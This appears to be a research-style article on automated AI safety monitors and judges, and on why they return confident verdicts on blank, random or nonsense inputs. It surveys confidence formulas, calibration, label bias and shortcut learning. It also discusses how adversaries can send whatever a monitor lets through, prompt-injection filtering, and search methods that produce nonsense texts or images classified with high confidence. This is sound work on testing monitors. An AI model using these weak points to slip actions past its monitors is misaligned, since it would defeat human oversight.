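# Confident verdicts on meaningless inputs as a test of automated safety monitors

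## Automated judges, their confidence scores and meaningless inputs

An automated judge is a model that returns a verdict on a text or a record of actions. Developers use these judges to grade answers, filter harmful requests and flag an AI agent's actions for human review. A judge works as a safety monitor when its verdict decides whether something passes, gets blocked or goes to review. Many judges also return a numerical confidence score, which other software acts on without anyone reading the text.

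Some automated judges return a confident verdict even when they have nothing to judge. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to choose among listed answers about documents that contained 800 tokens (word fragments) of boilerplate and no evidence. On a sentiment question with three options, the released version of the model chose the same option for 90.7% of these documents, and a version with extra training chose a single option for all of them. Another retrained version had a mean confidence of 0.83 on documents with no evidence, close to its mean confidence on documents with evidence.

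A confident verdict on a meaningless input (one without the information the judge's question needs) does not necessarily disqualify a monitor. A judge that has learned that nearly all messages are harmless may be right to call an empty message harmless, and a monitor may rarely receive empty messages in use. But logs do get cut short, scanners do produce noise, and anyone trying to evade a monitor can send whatever it lets through. The question is therefore what such a verdict lets us infer about the same judge's verdicts on inputs that matter. A null test gives a judge meaningless inputs to see whether it reports a signal where there is none.

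### Guard models, LLM judges and typed decision models

A guard model is a classifier trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. It typically screens both what goes into a chatbot and what comes out. *Exstill* (2026), which ran several current guard models on the same items, describes Meta's Llama Guard 4 as answering only safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard has a third label, Controversial, so evaluators must decide whether to count it as safe or unsafe. *Exstill* used whichever choice scored better on each benchmark, which can raise the model's score but not lower it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads the safety policy from its prompt and reasons before it answers, which makes it similar to an LLM judge.

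An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade or classify something. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), for instance, the judge receives a question, the answer to be judged and, for one of the two datasets, the passage that shows whether the answer is correct. Safety teams use the same setup to ask whether any action in an agent's transcript needs review. Anyone can change the question by rewriting the prompt, but every item requires a call to a large model.

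A typed decision model returns probabilities for options its caller lists, and generates no text. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) traces most of its parts to earlier classifiers. The main difference from an ordinary classifier is that the caller can supply new options with every request. TypeSafe AI released the hosted model Jev in September 2026, and Tang and Zheng found 28 papers on such models published between 19 and 24 September. Bespoke Labs, Together AI, Cloudflare and Perplexity released their own models within weeks, according to *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), and Microsoft followed in October (Smith, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*).

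*Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes the three kinds of question Jev accepts: yes/no statements (which TypeSafe calls Noul, short for Bernoulli), a Choice from a list, and a Score on a scale of described levels. Tang and Zheng list early uses that include screening for scam calls, for security flaws, and for alignment failures in other models' outputs. Delaunay tested open models of this type as filters against prompt injection (text written to take over a model's instructions), using 125 attacks and 125 harmless prompts. The best model with at least four billion parameters caught 95.2% of attacks with no false alarms, taking about 50 to 60 milliseconds per prompt. These judges can therefore be good on real content, and they are fast enough to check every step an agent takes.

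### Where the number comes from

The commonest source of confidence is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to the possible labels. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, gives the calculation for typed decision models. The model computes a score z for each option, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into shares of one:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σ exp(zₗ / T)

The sum runs over all the options on the list. A higher temperature, T, makes the shares more equal, and a lower one makes them less equal. With T = 1, two options whose scores differ by 3.5 get shares of 0.97 and 0.03. A language model can also provide label probabilities, since it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Brom notes that the probabilities of the listed options may then add up to less than 1, because the model could have written other text instead. In a typed decision model, they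 always add up to 1.

An LLM judge can also write its confidence as text. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, the judge must give a reason of at most 300 characters, then a probability between 0 and 1 that the answer is correct. The reason comes first so that the number can depend on it, since a model generates text from left to right. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) asks its LLM judges for a probability for every allowed label. The probabilities must sum to one, and the verdict must be a label with the highest probability. Neither procedure ensures that the written numbers match the model's internal probabilities.

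Agreement across repeated runs is another source of confidence scores. Deakin Applied AI's *I'm teaching AI to say I don't know* (2026) describes putting the same question to the model several times and comparing the answers. Agreement measures how repeatable an answer is, but an answer can be repeatable with no evidence behind it. *Bongard* (2026) asked eight chat models about a fair coin flip, 40 times each, and four answered "heads" every time. On a fair ten-sided die, seven of the eight gave "7" in at least 95% of trials. No single answer is a mistake, since any side may come up, but it would be a mistake to read 40 out of 40 as a probability of one. Jev, which states its probability directly, put 0.80 on heads, which is 0.30 too high. For typed decision models, agreement adds almost nothing, because Delaunay got identical outputs from the open models on repeated calls and would therefore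 find agreement whatever the input.

### Entropy, and what a "confidence" field contains

A caller who has the probabilities may still misread the field labelled "confidence", because providers compute it in different ways. Some of them use entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A verdict of 0.97 against 0.03 has an entropy of 0.0426 + 0.1518, or 0.19 bits. An even split between two options has an entropy of one bit, the maximum for two options, and complete certainty has an entropy of zero. With K options the maximum is log₂ K. Dividing the entropy by that maximum gives normalised entropy, which ranges from 0 to 1. One minus normalised entropy rises as the verdict gets sharper.

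Delaunay checked the confidence field against this formula, one minus normalised entropy, on 600 predictions from four open models. The largest discrepancy was 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error, so a caller who already has those models' probabilities learns nothing new from the field. On a fifth model, Clef-27B, the field holds the largest probability, rescaled so that an even split gives 0 and certainty gives 1. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) and *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) both report that Jev's documentation specifies the same rescaling for Choice questions. Neither formula uses any record of how often the model has been right.

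The results can differ widely. In one of Delaunay's examples, a model sorts an emergency patient into immediate, urgent or non-urgent care and returns p = (0.896, 0.061, 0.043).

| Formula for confidence | Value | Models that return it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability, p_max | 0.896 | Laya, an open-weight model, as "answer_confidence" |
| Rescaled maximum, (K · p_max − 1) / (K − 1) | 0.844 | Jev, Clef-27B |
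| One minus normalised entropy, 1 − H / log K | 0.632 | Tev1-0.8B, Tev1-4B, Nimble-9B, Clef-Flash-9B; Laya, as "confidence" |

A rule to act on any verdict with confidence above 0.85 would apply to this one if confidence means the largest probability, but not under either of the other formulas. A threshold is therefore meaningful only if the confidence formula is specified.

Scores from one confidence formula can only sometimes be converted to another. Brom proves that, for a fixed number of options, the largest probability and its rescaled version always rank verdicts in the same order, so each threshold on one has an exact equivalent on the other. Entropy also gives the same ranking when there are two options, but may not when there are three or more. For example, (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) has a larger maximum than (0.55, 0.45, 0), but the entropy formula gives the first a score of 0.14 and the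 second 0.37. Conversion also depends on the number of options. A largest probability of 0.90 becomes 0.80 on Jev's scale with two options and 0.89 with ten.

When the largest probability and the entropy formula ranked answers differently, the largest probability did better in Delaunay's audit. The gap was clearest for the smallest model on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words instead of meaning. In that test, a randomly drawn correct answer had a higher largest probability than a randomly drawn wrong one 67.7% of the time. This figure, called the AUROC, was 58.9% for the entropy formula and would be 50% by chance. Jev's Score questions, which a monitor might use to grade severity, use a different formula. Imperatrice and colleagues explain that it measures the spread around the most probable level, so a judge that splits its probability between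 adjacent grades of severity keeps more of its confidence than one that splits it between the two ends of the scale.

### Calibration, thresholds and false acceptance

A judge is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that, for example, nine in ten of its verdicts at 0.9 are correct. Brom tested Jev's calibration at the top of the scale, on a task where Jev had to identify what a user was asking for in Portuguese. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so 1.00 means anything from 0.995 upwards. Of its 728 answers at 1.00, 724 (99.45%) were correct, which is consistent with good calibration, allowing for the rounding. But calibration describes only groups of verdicts, and a caller could not have used confidence to tell the four wrong answers from the correct ones.

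The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between mean confidence and the share that were correct, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts at 0.95, of which 54 are correct, and 40 at 0.70, of which 24 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and like any average it can hide poor calibration on some types of input. In Brom's Portuguese data, the multilingual version of Laya had an ECE of 0.045 overall after recalibration, but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. The average also excludes any type of input missing from the test set, so if the test contains no blanks,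 the ECE can be excellent however the judge handles them.

Calibration can also be used to compare sources of confidence, and no source is better calibrated in every case. Delaunay read label probabilities directly from Google's Gemma4-8B and, separately, had the model write out its probabilities. On HANS, the written probabilities were much worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.378 against 0.144 for the label probabilities. On ordinary sentence pairs, the written probabilities were better, with an ECE of 0.045 against 0.286. The written condition used half as many items, but that alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

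A threshold is the minimum confidence at which software acts on a verdict by itself. Verdicts below it go to a person or a stronger judge. A judge abstains when it declines to give a verdict, usually so that someone else decides. A wrong verdict is either a false acceptance, where the judge calls something correct or safe that it should have rejected or flagged, or a false alarm, which is the reverse. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model, sorts the model's errors in this way and cautions that many of the apparent errors trace back to debatable labels in the benchmark. For a monitor, false acceptance is usually the more serious error, since nobody looks again at what has passed. It may also be the more likely one. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave yes/no verdicts on whether a response contained each required element,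 and 4.72% of them were wrong, mostly because it said yes when the element was missing.

Raising the threshold removes only low-confidence errors. Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev a reworded version of a well-known probability puzzle, and it chose the wrong answer in all 500 responses, with a mean confidence of about 95%. The puzzle had a clear meaning, so confident errors are not limited to meaningless inputs.

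### Kinds of meaningless input

Researchers have put quite different things to judges as "empty" inputs, and results from one kind may not carry over to another.

| Kind | Example | How a monitor may come to receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | An empty string, or spaces only | A tool call returns nothing |
| Constant or placeholder | "N/A", or the same stock sentence every time | A form field keeps its default value |
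| Random characters | "xq7 ;;vv lpzt" | Scanning noise, a damaged file |
| Word salad | Real words in random order | Faulty extraction from a page with columns |
| Evidence removed | A contract without the clause in question | Software cuts an input that exceeds the model's limit |
| No correct option offered | A refund request, with "spam" and "threat" as the only answers | The caller's list leaves out a case |
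| Fluent nonsense | Good grammar that says nothing to the point | A model pads out an answer it does not have |

Whether an input is meaningless depends on what is being judged. A page of boilerplate gives no evidence of sentiment, but it is enough to judge whether the text is in English. Meaningless inputs can also occur without anyone intending to trick the judge. Private AI's *Gibberish detection*, the documentation for a tool that finds names and similar items in text, warns that noise from scanning and random character sequences lead such models to report items that are not there. Models can also truncate inputs. Laya's multilingual version accepts 1,024 tokens and, as Brom points out, cuts off the rest without warning.

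A judge without evidence can still rely on its own beliefs. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) withheld the source material from an LLM judge that was looking for errors. The judge flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and the answer, 20% when it saw only the answer, and 15% when it had the source material. The question contained no evidence about the answer, but it seems to have prompted the judge to compare the answer with what it believed was correct. A blank input contains much less that could prompt such beliefs.

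A question can be flawed because none of its listed answers is correct. *JevBench* (2026) points out that a Choice question returns probabilities on the assumption that one of the listed answers is right, so a high probability may mean only that the other answers fit even worse. A caller can add a label such as "unknown" or "no_answer", as *JEV-as-a-Judge* does for some tasks. These labels describe the evidence rather than the judge's confidence, and a judge can be quite sure that a record is incomplete. Their usefulness also depends on how well the judge applies them. He and colleagues offered "insufficient information" as an answer to questions about patient records. On the dataset where the study's two models differed most, Jev found 56.3% of the cases that called for this answer, and the chat model Qwen Flash found 9.9%.

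An adversarial input is one that somebody chose or built to make the judge err, and it need not be meaningless. A prompt injection, for example, is adversarial but full of meaning. A lone punctuation mark, which some LLM judges have accepted as a correct answer, is meaningless, but it is adversarial only when someone sends it to fool the judge. A stale summary in an agent's log may be neither, since it has content, though false, and perhaps nobody intended any harm. It can still make a confidence score unreliable. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *What Can't Jev Decide?* that Jev's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well when the errors were its own (AUROC 0.83), but hardly better than chance when the errors came from a stale summary (AUROC 0.53).

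## Why a model can be certain about an input that means nothing

At least four mechanisms can produce a confident verdict on a meaningless input. A classifier's scores may grow as inputs get further from its training data. The formula that turns scores into probabilities can hide that none of the options fits. A model may have a default answer, or it may react to a fragment of the input that people would ignore. More than one of these mechanisms can affect the same judge.

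### Extrapolation far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of classifier approaches full confidence as its input moves away from the data. The theorem covers networks built with the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Take an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and multiply every number in it by α. For almost any x, there is a class k for which

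lim (α → ∞) exp(fₖ(αx)) / Σ exp(fᵣ(αx)) = 1

where fₖ is the network's score for class k and the sum runs over all the classes.

The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions. Within each region, every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The regions are convex, so a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it. As α grows, αx moves outwards along a straight line, which cannot leave a region and come back. Because the number of regions is finite, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the score for class k is α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed, and the gap between the top class and any other grows linearly with α. If the gap between two classes is 0.5α, for example, confidence is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20.

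The theorem requires only that no two classes have the same vₖ in any region, a condition Hein and colleagues call very weak. Raising the softmax temperature does not help, because it divides the gap by a constant and the gap still grows without limit. Rejecting low-confidence verdicts does not help either, because the verdicts on these inputs have high confidence.

Hein and colleagues also tested this by scaling up images of random noise until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor α was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Most of the scaled images were not valid because their pixel values exceeded the maximum. But when the researchers brought the values back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still got more than 95% confidence on all four datasets. Unscaled noise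 had a weaker effect. The CIFAR-10 classifier's mean confidence was 0.825 on this noise and 0.949 on real test images, while the digit classifier's was 0.463 and 0.991.

When Hein and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about noise images, its mean confidence on them fell to 0.100, which is an even split between ten classes, and its accuracy on real images stayed the same. They then searched for small changes to the noise images that would raise confidence, and the mean rose back to 0.985. Only training that included this kind of search kept confidence on the changed images low, at 0.112. So a judge may pass a null test because its training covered that kind of input, yet still give confident verdicts on very similar inputs.

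The theorem does not directly apply to text models. A text model looks up each token in a table of fixed vectors, called embeddings, and accepts a limited number of tokens. It therefore has a finite number of possible inputs, and the scaling factor α cannot go to infinity. Language models also typically contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network to a standard spread. This removes much of the effect of a larger input.

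In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that if an infinitely wide network has at least one layer-normalisation layer and trains until it converges, its expected output stays within a fixed bound, however far the input is from the training data. Without the layer, some training sets make the output grow without limit. As the theory predicts, small real networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it levelled off. However, Ziomek and colleagues also proved that some networks with normalisation fit their training data as well as possible and still have unbounded outputs, so the guarantee depends on how training arrives at the weights. The theorem also applies to networks that predict numbers, and a bound on a classifier's scores would not necessarily keep its confidence low, since a gap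 of 3.5 between the scores of two options gives a confidence of 0.97. Extrapolation is therefore still an unproven explanation for why text judges are certain about meaningless inputs.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs get less like the training data, a network's predictions often converge on a constant, and that this constant is often close to the best guess the model could make without seeing the input. This would explain why classifiers are often less confident about unfamiliar images, but it does not rule out confident verdicts. For a classifier with the usual training objective, the best constant guess is the share of each label in the training data. If 97% of a monitor's training examples were harmless, it would return 0.97 for "harmless" on any sufficiently strange input.

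One proposed remedy, which many automated judges lack, is to give the classifier an extra class for inputs that belong to none of the others. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitably designed extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence, and that in ReLU networks this class dominates the original classes far from the training data.

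### Probabilities over a closed list

A judge that may answer only "yes" or "no" has to divide all its probability between the two, however badly both of them fit. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, give the calculation for AnyJev, a method that gets typed decisions from ordinary language models. Of the model's probabilities for the next token, AnyJev keeps only those of the permitted labels, p(ℓⱼ), and divides each by their sum, m:

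m = Σ p(ℓⱼ),  p̃ⱼ = p(ℓⱼ) / m

Suppose the input is gibberish, and the model would most likely have replied with a sentence such as "I can't read this". It gives "yes" a probability of 0.004 and "no" a probability of 0.0001. Dividing each by their sum, 0.0041, rescales "yes" to 0.976 and "no" to 0.024. The caller sees a nearly certain "yes", although the model put more than 99.5% of its probability on other text. If another input gave "yes" 0.80 and "no" 0.02, the caller would see the same 0.976 and 0.024, because rescaling keeps only the ratio between the labels, which is 40 to 1 in both cases.

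This follows from arithmetic, but how often it matters has to be measured. Zhang and colleagues measured m, which they call the answer mass, for a range of models told to reply with the label only. On a public benchmark of typed decisions, the median was at least 0.995 for every model, so rescaling hardly changed the probabilities. On a yes/no question about prompt injection, the median was 0.710 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.408 for SmolLM2-1.7B.

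A large discarded mass, 1 − m, is a reason to distrust a verdict. Zhang and colleagues found an answer mass m of 0.000 for OpenAI's gpt-oss, because their prompt ended where the model was about to write a formatting marker instead of an answer. The rescaled answers still looked plausible, so the fault would have been hard to notice without m. But a high m is not evidence that the input meant anything, because m measures whether the model was about to give one of the listed answers, and a model may do that without any evidence. If the prompt requires "yes" or "no", a model that follows instructions may put all its probability on those two words even when the input is blank.

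Some typed decision models have no discarded probability to inspect. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) examines two such families of open models, LAYA and VON. In these models, adding the same amount to every option's score leaves the options' probabilities unchanged. Scores of 5 and 1.5 give probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, and so do scores of −8 and −11.5. So even if very low scores meant that neither option fitted, the output would not show it.

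A closed list of options does not by itself make a model favour one of them. When Azizi and colleagues replaced the definitions of both options with the same placeholder, VON returned exactly 0.5 for each. A judge with no basis for choosing can always return an even split, so a lopsided verdict on a meaningless input must have another cause.

### Default answers

Label bias is a model's tendency to favour certain answers regardless of the input. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) describes a simple way to measure it. The prompt contains a few film reviews labelled positive or negative, then "N/A" where the next review should be. An unbiased model would give both labels the same probability, but real models often favour one. Which label they favour depends on the choice, order and format of the example reviews, so the bias is a property of the model and prompt together. *RBCorr* (2026) describes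 the same procedure for yes/no questions, with "N/A" as the content of the question.

Some preferences are common across models. The language models that Zhang and colleagues tested tended to favour "Yes" over "No" and earlier letters over later ones. On two tasks with 20 options each, reversing the order of the options changed the answer for about a third of items, averaged over eleven models.

A simple model shows how a default could affect real inputs. Suppose that the gap between a judge's scores for "safe" and "unsafe" is b + e, where b is the default, a fixed preference for "safe", and e is the evidence in the text. With b = 3.5, the judge calls a blank input (e = 0) safe with a confidence of 0.97. A text with strong evidence of harm, e = −5, has a gap of −1.5, so the judge correctly calls it unsafe with a confidence of 0.82. A text with weaker evidence of harm, e = −2, has a gap of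 1.5, so the default causes the judge to accept it wrongly as safe, also with a confidence of 0.82.

Real judges are probably not this simple. Zhang and colleagues used a similar model for list position, in which each position adds a fixed amount to an option's score. If that model were exact, averaging the scores over every rotation of the list would completely remove the effect of order. But with averaging, the share of answers that changed when the list was reversed fell from 33% to 14% on one task and from 33% to 18% on the other. Much of the bias behaves like a fixed amount, but some depends on the particular input or on which options are next to each other. If label preferences behave the same way, a test on blanks would reveal only part of them.

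Azizi and colleagues measured how often a judge's decision on a real input matches its default, the decision it gives on an empty input. They call this rate state-blindness. They used synthetic support tickets with two possible answers, each correct half the time, so a perfect judge would match its default on 50% of tickets. When the options were called "escalate" and "hold", one LAYA model matched its default on 63.4% of tickets and was 74.2% accurate. When they were called "A" and "B", it matched on 52.4% and was 89.3% accurate. Llama-3.1-8B, when given misleading option names, matched its default on every ticket. Both models give a verdict on an empty ticket, but LAYA still uses the content of real tickets, while Llama with misleading names does not.

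The LAYA result involves a second bias, which concerns the options rather than the input. Each option in a request has a short name and a definition, and a monitor's operator would write the policy in the definition. Azizi and colleagues found that, on ordinary classification tasks, the LAYA model was about as accurate without the definitions (85.6%) as with them (84.9%). When the names contradicted the definitions, accuracy fell to 13.6%, because the model mostly followed the names. An operator who defines "unsafe" in an unusual way may therefore get verdicts based on the word's ordinary meaning.

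A model may give a lopsided answer to a meaningless input for reasons other than label bias. *LAMPO* (2024) points out that if the options include "neutral" or "non-hate", a model may reasonably put much of its probability there when it sees "N/A". The placeholder itself may also carry information. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that when both the question and the answer read "N/A", models lean towards saying that the answer follows from the question, apparently because the two strings match. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) avoids this problem by using random words from the task's own texts, but some of those words may still point to a label. The evidence for label bias is therefore much stronger when several kinds of meaningless input get the same answer.

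### Shortcuts that survive without the meaning

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right label in the training data but is not what people mean by the label. A model that relies on a shortcut may remain confident about a meaningless input if the input still contains the pattern.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that people cannot recognise but that classifiers label with near certainty. Their program changed images at random and kept each new one that scored higher for some class than any earlier image. Against a network trained on handwritten digits, images that started as random pixels reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations and still looked like static. The method worked less well against a network trained on ImageNet, which contains 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The median confidence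 there was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence. When the program built its images from regular shapes and patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the search needed to find only the features that distinguish a class from the others, not the whole object. For example, the regular image labelled "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one labelled "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated a feature several times, and removing the extra copies often lowered confidence a little, which fits this account. The researchers also retrained the digit network with the fooling images as a separate class, but new searches still fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining. The fooling images are adversarial inputs, since the program selected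 them for their scores. They prove that a network can be very confident about a meaningless image, but they are little evidence of how often random noise would produce such confidence.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, started from real text and deleted words. They defined the importance of a word as the drop in the model's confidence when that word is missing:

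g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

Here f(y | x) is the probability of the model's original answer y, and x₋ᵢ is the input without word i. The method, called input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word while the answer stays the same. The researchers applied it to questions about a paragraph, questions about a picture, and pairs of sentences where the model judged whether the second followed from the first. On average, between 1.5 and 2.3 words remained. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

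On the shortened versions, people's score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 for the paragraph questions, and their accuracy fell from 76.1% to 40.6% for the picture questions. For sentence pairs where the second sentence contradicted the first, accuracy fell only from 76.2% to 60.6%, so some of the shortened inputs still had some meaning. Feng and colleagues also shortened only one part of each input and left the paragraph, the picture or the first sentence intact. One question about the colour of a flower shrank to "flower?", and the model still answered "yellow", which is not a strange answer given that it still had the picture. The experiment is better evidence that models ignore much of the question than that they are confident about meaningless inputs.

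Feng and colleagues suggest that the models stay confident because training never teaches them to be unsure about damaged inputs. To test this, they trained the models further, rewarding uncertain (high-entropy) predictions on the shortened examples. Accuracy on normal examples hardly changed. The average number of words left after reduction rose from 2.27 to 4.97 for the paragraph questions, but only from 1.50 to 2.20 for the sentence pairs and from 2.30 to 2.87 for the picture questions. This training helped, but the models could still lose most of their input without changing their answers.

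In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) tested whether the few pixels left after most of an image is removed contain a genuine signal. For each CIFAR-10 image, they kept the 5% of pixels that best preserved the classifier's confidence in its own answer and set the rest to zero. Three types of network were almost as accurate on these remnants as on whole images (92.5% in both cases for one of them), and their mean confidence was slightly higher, by 0.012 to 0.035. Four people classified such remnants correctly 19.2% of the time, compared with roughly 94% for people who see the whole images. When the researchers kept a random 5% of pixels instead, the networks were right about 10% of the time, which is chance for ten classes.

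Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only the selected 5% of pixels, and these were also about as accurate as networks trained on whole images. They concluded that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset, and called reliance on such patterns overinterpretation. However, the first network's answer determined which pixels to keep, so the selection itself may have revealed the class. A control avoided this problem by training and testing networks on a random 5% of pixels. These networks were right 50% to 54% of the time, about five times chance. So scattered pixels carry information that people can hardly use, though perhaps less than the main result suggests.

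Unlike a default answer, a shortcut can make a model accurate, so ordinary testing may not reveal it. In MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, Carter describes overinterpretation as "a dataset problem", because the training data reward a model for learning such patterns. A shortcut may still cause errors on real images. Carter and colleagues found that the classifiers needed fewer pixels to reach a given confidence on images they got wrong than on images they got right. This is a correlation, but it is one of the few findings that directly link confidence on remnants of an input to mistakes on the whole input.

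*Annealing Genetic-based Preposition Substitution for Text Rubbish Example Generation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to seven newer text classifiers on five datasets, with tasks such as judging film reviews. About 95% of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the examples were replaced with prepositions, and mean confidence in the original label rose from 94.67% to 97.17%. A glowing review of the film *Chicago* became "before is as, across, through, up for in its within", and confidence that it was positive rose from 99% to 100%. As in the experiment with fooling images, a search selected the replacements that kept confidence high, so prepositions chosen at random would presumably be less likely to do so.

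The same group has since used stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "of" that carry little meaning alone. Scholat's *One paper has been accepted by IEEE TNNLS* gives the abstract of that study, which covers six datasets and seven models and again finds that models make the same predictions on nonsense, with even higher confidence. The abstract mentions only in general terms that large language models share the weakness, so the evidence for smaller classifiers is much more detailed.

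*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) comes closer to input reduction on current language models. Its method deletes characters from prompts containing worked examples, as long as the content of the model's output stays the same. It removed 65.3% of the characters on average. Larger models tolerated more deletion (85.8% for Llama-3.3-70B, 51.7% for Llama-3.1-8B). Prompts with several examples are repetitive, so what remains may still state the task, and the result does not show that the models respond to nonsense. Deletion tests on language models also need to check that people can no longer answer from what remains, as Feng and colleagues did.

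It is unclear whether different models share the same shortcuts. One of Carter's networks classified a set of remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design reached only 25.8% on them. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that three models related to the language model BERT gave the same labels as BERT to most nonsense texts made for it. A second model may therefore catch the first one's confident mistakes in some cases and repeat them in others.

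### What each mechanism predicts

The mechanisms make different predictions about how a judge will treat meaningless inputs, so experiments can help to tell them apart.

| Mechanism | State of the evidence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Proved for ReLU networks with unlimited inputs; only proposed for text models | Confidence rises as inputs get less like the training data, and different kinds of gibberish may get different verdicts |
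| Closed list | Follows from the formula; measured in some language models | Confidence falls when the caller adds an option that fits, such as "not enough information" |
| Label bias | Measured in many language models and some typed decision models | Blanks, placeholders and random characters mostly get the same verdict, which may change when the caller renames or reorders the options |
| Shortcuts | Measured in image and text classifiers; less well documented in large language models | The verdict depends on which fragments remain, and selected fragments get more confidence than random ones |

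One meaningless input is rarely enough to tell these explanations apart. If a judge labels a blank input "safe" with 0.97 confidence, the cause could be a default answer, a closed list of options that makes a slight preference look like certainty, or a training set in which nearly everything was safe. Varying the input helps identify shortcuts, and varying the options helps identify label bias and the effect of a closed list.

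## What a confident verdict on a meaningless input implies about a monitor

Whether a confident verdict on a meaningless input is an error depends on what the right verdict would have been. There are four possibilities.

| Situation | Example | Right output | Does a confident verdict count against the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question has an answer, and the judge gives it | The judge marks a blank exam answer as incorrect | "Incorrect", with high confidence | No |
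| The question has an answer, and the judge misses it | The judge marks the blank exam answer as correct | "Incorrect", with high confidence | Yes |
| The input leaves the question open, and the judge can show this | Does a contract allow early termination, when the page with that clause is missing? | Spread-out probabilities, or an abstention | Yes |
| The input leaves the question open, and the interface forbids abstention | The caller's software accepts only "spam" or "threat" for a refund request | There is none | No, the fault is in the interface |

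A judge can miss the right answer even when the caller has listed it. TypeSafe advises callers to add an option such as "other" or "none of the above", and *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) tested whether Jev uses it. On short sums such as a + b − c, Jev chose the right result 99% of the time when it was on the list. When the right result was missing, which made "None" correct, Jev chose "None" only 7% of the time. These misses count against the judge, but they also depend on the form of the question. When Jev judged each result in a separate yes/no question, it rejected all three wrong results 99% of the time. An operator should therefore test a monitor with the type of question it will answer in use.

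If an input does not settle the question, a judge can do no better than to return the base rates, meaning how often each label is right for inputs of that kind. If the labels are equally common, confidence should be split evenly between them, but if 97% of such inputs are harmless, 0.97 for "harmless" is correct. High confidence is an error only when the base rates do not support it. The documents without evidence in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* give an idea of how large the error can be. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 35.6% of the time over five questions, and no judge could expect to do better without evidence. The released model was right 26.4% of the time, about as often as a random guess. The retrained version with a mean confidence of 0.83 was therefore far more confident than the base rates could justify, as was another with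 a mean of 0.67.

A model may also put all its probability on one answer because its training rewards that. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (2025) points out that a model meant to be right as often as possible should put all its probability on the most likely answer, even though other answers remain possible. That output is not a mistake in itself, but it no longer measures confidence, so an operator who applies a threshold to it will accept guesses.

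A judge that is forced to choose must label even a meaningless input, but if it returns probabilities, it can still spread them evenly. High confidence is therefore harder to excuse than the label. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) gave three typed decision models lists in which every option was wrong. Jev and Liquid AI's d1 answered every list, with mean confidences between 0.49 and 0.87. Most lists in the study's datasets have ten options, so an even split would usually give each option 0.10. The third model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, can refuse a question and return no probabilities. Some of Jev's and d1's confidence may be legitimate, because one wrong option can fit better than the rest, but a blank input fits no option better than another.

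### When a harm classifier calls gibberish harmless

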